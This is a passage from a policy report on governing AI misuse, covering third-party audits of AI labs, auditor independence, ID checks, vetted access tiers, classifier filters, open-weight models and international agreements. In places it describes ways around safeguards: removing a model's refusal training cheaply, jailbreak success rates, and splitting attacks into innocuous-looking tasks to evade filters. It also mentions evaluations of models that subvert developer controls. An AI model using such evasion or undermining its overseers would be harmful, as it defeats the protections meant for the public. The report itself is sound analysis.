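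NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

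Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from such conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no document, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also helps OpenAI keep failures private when they are hard to document.

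Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair. The assessors have also secured the right to describe the limits of their work. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI will have to explain itself if it refuses a reasonable request.

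### Few of these reviews examine misuse

An audit could rate Anthropic and OpenAI highly on nearly everything in the table without showing whether a criminal can use their models. The questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern models that subvert their developer's controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic's August report includes a new threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but METR's two reviews covered the sections on misalignment and automated research.

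The focus is understandable after several agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Some of the work may carry over to misuse, since auditors learn how a company keeps records and responds to warnings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped reanalyse the laboratory trial, so its assessments may come closer to covering misuse. But the most prominent reviews of 2026 left out intentional misuse, which Brundage and colleagues put first in their list of four risks that a frontier audit should cover.

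Misuse may be easier to audit than loss-of-control risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of loss-of-control risk lags behind talk of "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims about it that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Many claims about misuse are more concrete. For example, auditors can check whether a filter is running on a service and whether banned customers have come back.

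Staged misuse attempts would also let auditors estimate what share of attempts the company catches, a figure no threat report contains. If auditors made 200 independent fraud attempts through ordinary accounts and the company caught 150, its true catch rate for attempts of that kind would probably lie between about 69 and 81 per cent. A customer or regulator could compare that estimate with last year's or with a competitor's.

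### Certificates from licensed auditors

Fathom, an American think tank, has a proposal that would give companies a reason to pay for such checks. It wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its vice president, Shana Mansbach, explained the plan at a February 2026 panel recorded by Digital Watch. The government would decide on the outcomes it wants, such as child safety, data privacy or keeping systems under control. Private IVOs would design and update the tests, and certify the systems that passed. Mansbach argues that governments move too slowly, and have too few technical experts, to do this work themselves.

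A certified company would benefit in three ways:

- **Legal protection.** If someone sued over a harm, the court would begin by presuming that the company had taken proper care. The injured person could still win by producing evidence that it hadn't.
- **Insurance.** Mansbach said that insurers were refusing to cover products that use AI. A certificate would give them some basis for judging the risk.
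- **A market advantage.** Buyers could look for a seal, much as they look for the UL safety mark on electrical goods. A school superintendent choosing a chatbot, for example, has no practical way to test one.

The seal would probably do the least against misuse, because the victims are usually not the customers. A software firm that buys a coding agent gains little from knowing that the seller keeps hackers off the same service, and might resent the extra filters. Insurance would address this problem better, because an insurer that pays for damage to third parties has a reason to care about them. Gregory Allen, who chaired the panel, pointed out that aerospace companies need a quality certificate to get insurance, so insurers can enforce a standard even where no law does. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies,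 because such exclusions would remove the incentive.

The legal protection is the most valuable benefit for the company, but also the most dangerous for everyone else, because victims of misuse rarely have access to the developer's records. The families in Tumbler Ridge are suing OpenAI, which, according to the province, refused to share the chat history. If OpenAI had held a certificate, the families might also have had to overcome a presumption in its favour. The protection would be easier to accept if the certificate covered only harms that the IVO had tested for, and if victims who sue could obtain the audit file.

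None of the outcomes Mansbach listed deals directly with hacking or weapons. A government could add ones that do, as the FRONTIER Act would by having IVOs judge catastrophic risk at the largest developers. The government would then have to set a pass mark, such as how many hours a filter must withstand experts trying to break it.

Hiroki Hibuka, a Kyoto University professor on the same panel, doubted that executives would seek verification without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments buy only verified AI. Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal, with stricter requirements for health and defence. A large public contract might persuade a company that cares little about seals to seek verification, but the rule would not affect developers who never sell to governments.

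### When the client pays the auditor

One objection to IVOs is that developers would choose and pay them. Mansbach expects competition among IVOs to produce better tests, but they might also compete for clients by being lenient.

A well-documented example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, which audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They kept Enron, whose fees might reach $100 million a year, according to an internal email about the meeting. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed an internal expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron later admitted that it had overstated its profits for years, and by December it was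 bankrupt. The Powers report, a 2002 inquiry by a committee of Enron's own board, concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities.

Some of the same pressures exist in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* states that AI companies have in many cases paid the organisations that review them, and have lured staff away from those organisations with better pay. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Even Transluce, which takes no fee from OpenAI, hopes to return in 2027 for a larger assessment.

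METR's published work looks more independent than Andersen's. Its researchers called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in six months, the second time while Anthropic held a veto over the review. They also agreed both times that the risk was low, and they may have been right. Critics who treat every agreement as a sign of capture leave METR no way to prove its independence. But METR is one nonprofit with a reputation to protect, and dozens of auditors in a commercial market might behave differently.

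The government could assign the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, suggests that this can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

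The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to assignment alone. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A government might also abuse the power to assign auditors, for example by sending a hostile one to a developer it was already facing in court. Drawing names at random from a list of licensed auditors would prevent this, but at present the list would be very short. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

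The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes another way to keep evaluators from being paid directly by their clients. AI companies would give money to an independent nonprofit, which would fund the evaluators. Congress would also authorise a self-regulatory organisation to certify the evaluators and enforce standards. The fund would weaken the link between a lenient report and next year's fee. The self-regulatory organisation needs more care, because it could bring the conflict of interest back if AI companies had too much influence over it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models themselves, which would reduce reliance on private auditors for the greatest dangers.

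A separate body could also oversee the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect accounting firms and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

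Such a body would expose some poor audits but wouldn't prevent them all. In about 40 per cent of the audits that the accounting board reviewed in 2022, its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The threat to withdraw accreditation is also hard to carry out when there are few auditors. Andersen's collapse left large companies with four major firms to choose from, and a regulator that closed one of the few qualified AI auditors might leave some developers without an auditor.

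## Controlling access and monitoring use

Between audits, the developer decides who gets an account, which requests go through and what happens to customers who seem dangerous. Europe and the United States have no legal equivalent of China's duty to cut off and report users who break the law, and developers there mostly follow their own rules.

### Checking who the customer is

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for identification. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may ask for it before a customer can use certain products or models. A person photographs an original passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a selfie. A business gives details such as its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a banned user can't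 easily return with the same passport. Anyone who fails the check keeps the access they already had.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, run by the outside company Persona, which holds the images. Customers may face the check when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short third-party summary, reports that the check has applied since July to personal accounts where Anthropic suspects abuse or an under-age user.

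An identity check establishes who someone is but doesn't reveal what they intend. A person planning a first crime will pass, and so would the local staff of the Russian front institute in Latin America, who had real names and apparently didn't know whom they worked for. But the check does make a ban harder to evade. The operator of the virus researchers' platform would have needed a new person with a genuine document for each new identity.

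### Fewer refusals for vetted users

Security staff often test a system by attacking it, so a model that refuses to help any attacker also refuses them. Developers therefore relax the safeguards for people who can prove what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
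| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

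A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A criminal could register a company and wait a year, but certified staff and a real client are harder to fake. Anthropic asks applicants only to attest that they have security controls, such as background checks on employees.

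The programme also limits how access can spread. An approved firm can use Claude to do security work for clients if it gets separate approval, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let those clients send requests to the model themselves. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer work with long-lived keys (keys are the codes that software uses to reach a model). A French-speaking activist used stolen keys of a similar kind to hide among paying customers for a month.

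OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for organisations that carry out advanced tests. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. Individuals can get only Blue, and since October they have needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI has acknowledged that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It has not said how many people this affected or whether the fault had let in anyone unsuitable.

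In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary. The company keeps its most capable biology models in a separate programme, which has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Another scheme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, gives access to vetted partners who build defences against biological threats.

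These checks should work well against a lone amateur with no institutional affiliation, but they are weaker against someone at a respectable institution. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, whose credentials would have satisfied almost any reviewer. A state weapons programme could also supply a real address, qualified staff and a research purpose consistent with its mission. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

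### Filters on requests and answers

The filters, which are small AI systems called classifiers, apply in full to customers without special access. When the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 detects a forbidden topic, it passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but it should be less useful to an attacker.

Harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

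Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, so it launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter, cutting the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. People can now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

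The 85 per cent figure doesn't show what share of harmless requests the filter still catches, which could have fallen from 10 per cent to 1.5 or from 1 per cent to 0.15. Anthropic gave no detection rate either, only an assurance that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and risky research, so customers can't tell whether it now misses more of what it should catch.

In 2025, Anthropic published jailbreak and refusal rates for an early version of these filters. Out of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against the model without filters and 4.4 per cent against the model with them. The refusal rate for ordinary customer traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, a difference that was not statistically significant in that sample. Current models and attacks are different, so these numbers can't replace the missing figures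 for current systems.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The filter is meant to block all of these.
- High-risk work that attackers and professionals both do, such as breaking into a system to test it. Fable 5 blocks this too, because the filter can't tell who has permission.
- Lower-risk work, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Much of it gets through, but the filter still blocks a large fraction.
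- Benign work, such as repairing a known flaw. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a lot of lower-risk work to maintain what it calls a "safety margin", which means the filter only passes requests that look very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more attackers but also blocks more honest programmers. Anthropic widened it for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking, but also improved the filter so that it produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

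The hacking filter covers fraud only if it involves malware or some other link to hacking. Anthropic has separate filters for some of the topics this filter leaves out, but does not say whether fraud is one of them. This matters because fraud is much more common than sabotaging a power grid.

Anthropic also charges customers for requests that its biology filter blocks before an answer begins, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filter. An attacker who tries thousands of variations gets a much larger bill than a vaccine researcher who triggers the filter once. Anthropic applies the charge only in the categories where it finds false alarms are rarest, which don't include hacking.

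### Review, bans and reports

Blocking a request doesn't stop the person who sent it from sending others. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 split its work into tasks that looked legitimate one at a time, so detecting it required looking at the pattern across many requests. Anthropic calls this offline monitoring, and it requires records. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must normally let the company keep their data for this purpose. Some organisations, however, have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models and can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping what they send. They may have good reasons, such as protecting their customers' secrets, but the exemption leaves Anthropic with the least data for monitoring users who also face the fewest refusals.

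When a developer suspects an account of misuse, it can slow the user down, temporarily limit access or close the account. Anthropic's reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its rules and signing up from an unsupported country. A banned user can appeal, and staff can investigate. Someone who fails OpenAI's identity check has less recourse, because the company's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain it.

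A developer can also report misuse to the police. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* reports that Anthropic used to require a subpoena before it shared personal information and conversations with law enforcement, and now needs only a "good faith belief" that it should. Identity documents seem better protected, since Anthropic promises to share them only when the law requires it. The looser rule would let the company warn the police in a case like Tumbler Ridge without waiting for a court, but would not require it to.

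A banned customer can switch to a competitor, so Microsoft wants governments to set up protected ways for companies to share information about dangerous customers. If one company flags someone by mistake, that person could lose access everywhere, so a shared list would need an appeal process that all participating companies respect.

### A million false alarms

The harm from such mistakes depends on how many there are, and even an excellent detector makes many when malicious users are rare. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, about as many as ChatGPT, and one in a million is malicious, or 1,200 in total. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would raise about 1,190 true alarms and about 1.2 million false ones.

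If *b* is the share of users who are malicious, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest users it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged user is malicious is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With these numbers, about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. For even half the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag only one honest user in a million.

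The example also makes the detector look more accurate than it would be in practice, because it counts one decision per user, while real filters check each request. If an honest person sends 100 requests, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5 per cent. At that rate, about 114 million people would be wrongly flagged at least once.

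A second check greatly improves the results. Suppose reviewers look at everyone the detector flagged, recognise 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the honest ones, and a senior team then repeats the review with the same accuracy. The table shows the result, along with an alternative in which the company runs the detector only on the million users who ask detailed questions about pathogens, a group that includes half of the malicious users.

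| Method | Malicious users flagged | Malicious users missed | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on everyone | 1,188 | 12 | 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| Detector, then one review | 1,069 | 131 | 12,000 | 8% |
| Detector, then two reviews | 962 | 238 | 120 | 89% |
| Detector on the pathogen group only | 594 | 606 | 999 | 37% |

Each review clears some malicious users along with the honest ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the detector. If both are suspicious of anyone who mentions anthrax, reviewers will repeat the detector's mistake of flagging a veterinary student. Narrowing the group helps because malicious users make up a larger share of it, but the company then misses nearly everyone who is planning other kinds of misuse.

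Reviewing 1.2 million alarms at ten minutes each would also take 200,000 hours. A large company could manage that once a year with about 110 full-time staff, but it would need around 5,000 if the detector produced that many alarms every week. For each malicious user in the first review, strangers would read conversations from about a thousand honest people, which may concern their health, marriage or legal troubles.

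False alarms also affect users unevenly. Most people barely notice a rate of 0.1 per cent, but a toxicologist may find that the filter blocks nearly every work-related question. Vetted access is partly meant to fix this. It moves specialists into a group small enough for staff to examine each application, but it requires more paperwork, reduces privacy, and doesn't help legitimate researchers whose institution or country isn't eligible.

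A sensible company would match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Sending a request to a weaker model does little harm if the filter is wrong, so the filter can do it as soon as it flags the request. A ban needs a human review, and a report to the police needs more than that, because even after two reviews in this example, one in nine people reported would be innocent.

### Models that anyone can download

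All these checks run on the developer's computers or through its accounts, so they don't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users can undo that. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid it in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In their tests the altered model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

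The further open models trail closed ones, the longer checks on closed models can delay misuse. The AI Security Institute found a gap of six to ten months in hacking, but that finding dates from 2025, and "some months" is about as precise as the evidence allows in December 2026. Nobody has shown that the same lag holds for biology. If it does, an open-weight model with the abilities of Fable 5, which was already on the market in June 2026, would arrive between December 2026 and April 2027, without Anthropic's filter.

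There is still a serious case for openness. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports on a July letter to American policymakers, which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that downloadable models widen access and give users more control over how they run them.

That control can be valuable to defenders. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company or having a filter block its staff as suspected criminals. No one can withdraw the model overnight, as happened to users of Fable in June when the US government imposed export controls. Researchers can examine the inside of an open model and repeat each other's experiments on the same version, which most outside evaluators of closed models cannot do. Open models also give businesses a choice of suppliers.

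The argument about poorer countries is stronger than it may seem to people in Washington. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude everywhere. A bank's security team in an excluded country faces the same attackers as one in London but can't apply for the same help. It can download an open-weight model for free immediately, although the largest ones need expensive chips to run.

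Some of those making the case also have money at stake, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Microsoft hosts the letter, and The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) points out that open-weight models create business for companies that rent out computing power.

The misuse risk from a new open model depends on how much it adds to the models already available. A criminal gains little from a model that is no better than one they could already download, so restricting it would have serious downsides and prevent little misuse. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own hacking filter. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but prefers to let it find the ones they can, so that defenders can repair them. As open models improve, fewer abilities will be worth blocking on closed ones.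 The case for restriction is stronger when an open model is the first to offer a dangerous ability, because its developer can never recall it.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

A person with full control of a model still needs things the model can't supply. Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires obtaining DNA, running a large model requires computing power, and hacking into a company usually requires a flaw the company hasn't fixed. Each requirement gives someone else a chance to intervene, whichever model the attacker used.

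Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, their staff ask who the customer is and why they want it. But Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The scientists tested this on computers and did not make the toxins.

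Much of this screening is voluntary. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 whose members agree to check both sequences and customers, but suppliers don't have to join. A 2024 US framework required laboratories with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. It didn't cover private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Microsoft was still calling for stronger customer and sequence screening in December 2026. A law requiring every supplier to screen would be one of the more useful measures against biological misuse, since it would work equally well whether the buyer had used a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

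Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check their customers in a similar way. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for this on 8 December 2026, when the company published its proposals. Providers would identify the customers obtaining frontier-scale computing or special access to dangerous capabilities, and whoever ultimately controlled them. They would also watch for signs that a customer was evading the rules, had lost control of the account or was seriously misusing it. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and wants them to cover intermediaries.

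Smith argues that this would add protection for open-weight models. It could, because many people who want to run a large open-weight model have to rent the chips. But removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, and so does running a small model. Checks that began only at frontier scale would therefore miss most people who misuse an existing model, though they would catch someone training a new one. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) describes a broader version, in which cloud providers would have to know the customers who access AI models. That would cover more of the misuse, but it would also apply to an enormous number of ordinary businesses.

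Monitoring AI use could produce an overwhelming number of reports. In banking, American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. A cloud provider also sees less than a bank does. It knows who pays and how many chips they use, but to learn what a customer asks the model, it would have to inspect data that the customer expects to be private.

No general American rule requires these checks today. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers of cloud providers, and nearly three years later Smith was still asking for a mandate. Microsoft says it already runs checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its service for using AI models. The company wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill.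 Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum checks, since a customer turned away in one country could otherwise rent the same chips in another.

Repairing software faster protects it even when nobody knows who the attacker is. Once a hospital has patched a flaw, no attacker can exploit it there, whatever model they use. Microsoft suggests that governments and companies use the months between a breakthrough in a closed model and its spread to other models, including open ones, to strengthen the systems that the new ability could be used to attack. Developers of closed models can also let defenders use them first. Anthropic, for example, admits the volunteers who maintain open-source software to its Defense Access tier.

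After finding a flaw, defenders still have to repair it and get the repair installed. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its repair, so users need to install a published repair before attackers can do this. AI speeds up the work of both attackers and defenders, but a hospital may have to test a repair for weeks before it can safely restart its equipment. At the February panel recorded by Digital Watch, Stephen Clare argued more broadly for hardening digital infrastructure over trying to prevent every harmful use.

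Legal requirements to fix security flaws are patchy. A 2021 directive set deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but it did not bind private companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to deal with flaws in their digital products, and most of its requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. The Act can make manufacturers offer a fix, but customers still have to install it.

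## What international forums have agreed and who checks it

National checks on AI work better if other countries have them too. Governments have been meeting about this since 2023, at a series of summits, in the G7, at the UN and, in 2026, in talks between the United States and China. These meetings have produced declarations, a shared body of evidence and some joint testing. None of the agreements below is a treaty or gives inspectors the right to enter a developer's offices.

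| Forum | Who agreed | What they promised | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop policies for them | No | Nobody |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they can't control | No, but some laws now require a framework | Nobody officially; a nonprofit keeps a list |
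| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | No | Nobody |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | To spread access to AI and its benefits | No | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments wrote it; companies choose whether to follow it | Eleven actions, including testing and incident reporting | No | Companies report on themselves; the OECD publishes the reports |
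| Network of government institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | To develop shared ways of testing models | No | Members compare methods with one another |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries sent delegations | To continue the discussion | No | Nobody |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | Both governments | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No | Each government judges for itself |

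### From Bletchley to Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit in England, the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models, so misuse was on the agenda from the start. The summit also commissioned a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed that governments should help test models before release.

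In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The Paris summit's statement contained none, so even the UK's government testers use developers' own thresholds.

The Paris summit focused more on investment and access. The United States refused to sign its statement, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the series, also refused, partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough. Both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, but it was mainly about access, skills and economic benefit. The number of signatures has roughly tripled since Bletchley while the texts have placed lighter demands on anyone who develops a dangerous model, so signatures are a poor measure of progress on misuse.

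### The G7's questionnaire

The Hiroshima code deals with misuse more directly than the later summit declarations. Companies are asked to test their models, look for patterns of misuse after release and share information about incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected companies' accounts of how they follow the code. The companies fill in a questionnaire covering seven areas, and the OECD publishes their answers in full, according to Longterm Wiki. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

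The OECD does not audit the answers to the questionnaire. A company can describe its process for detecting misuse without mentioning how often the process fails. But every respondent gets the same questions, which makes a vague answer easier to spot. A company that gives a false answer might also be punished in its home country, because many countries penalize businesses that deceive the public.

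Researchers used public statements to score 16 companies on similar promises they had made to the White House. The results, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, averaged 62 per cent for red teaming but only 17 per cent for the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Because the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, a company with excellent security that it never discussed would get the same zero as one with no security.

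### What happened to the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments are the clearest test of a voluntary promise because one part was specific and had a deadline. Sixteen companies said they would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. They would define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. The commitments set up no body to judge the frameworks. Companies were to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing the risks.

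METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four more companies that joined later. The organisation's undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what the twenty had published:

- Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.
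- 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing.

That is 60 per cent, or slightly less without xAI's framework, which the list still marks as a draft. Of the companies without a framework, Zhipu and Minimax are a bigger concern than Inflection because they release capable open-weight models. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it may have had little to write a framework about.

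The published frameworks are hard to compare because they differ so much. Magic planned to run its full set of danger tests once its models scored 50 per cent on a public coding benchmark. Naver planned to assess its models every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. In 2025 xAI aimed to answer fewer than one in 20 requests from a forbidden list. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. An outsider with the list of requests could test whether xAI met its target, but would struggle to say whether that target was stricter than Naver's schedule.

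The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also notes that five large developers published or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The improvement may therefore be due more to the law than to the promise made in Seoul.

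Companies have done worse at keeping the most demanding part of the promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers believe Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Even so, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Mistral and xAI, which both signed in Seoul, failed, as did DeepSeek, which did not sign. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so its grades may be harsh. But anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

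Anthropic justified its change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone. It also supports rules that apply to everyone, because it means that a voluntary pledge lasts only as long as competitors keep theirs.

Nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments against a company that falls behind on them, but some governments can now compel such a company under their own laws. California can fine a large developer that fails to publish a framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the Commission a framework for any model that poses systemic risk. Mistral has signed the code, so the Commission might receive a framework that the public has not seen. These rules do little about a Chinese developer whose revenue is below California's threshold and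 who lets people anywhere download its models.

A dispute over one OpenAI model shows how a law can change what happens when a company is accused of breaking its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with a launch. One of its examples is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as a high hacking risk. The group alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by leaving out safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Two years earlier, such an allegation could only have embarrassed OpenAI, but California's attorney general can now take the company to court.

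### Institutes that test together

The network of government institutes does more practical work than the summits. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have run three joint tests, the first in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, and an institute in London might not have the staff to notice.

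The network published its third test, on AI agents, in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The inclusion of fraud is welcome because laws and company tests tend to concentrate on catastrophes. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Security Institute's list of participants does not include the United States.

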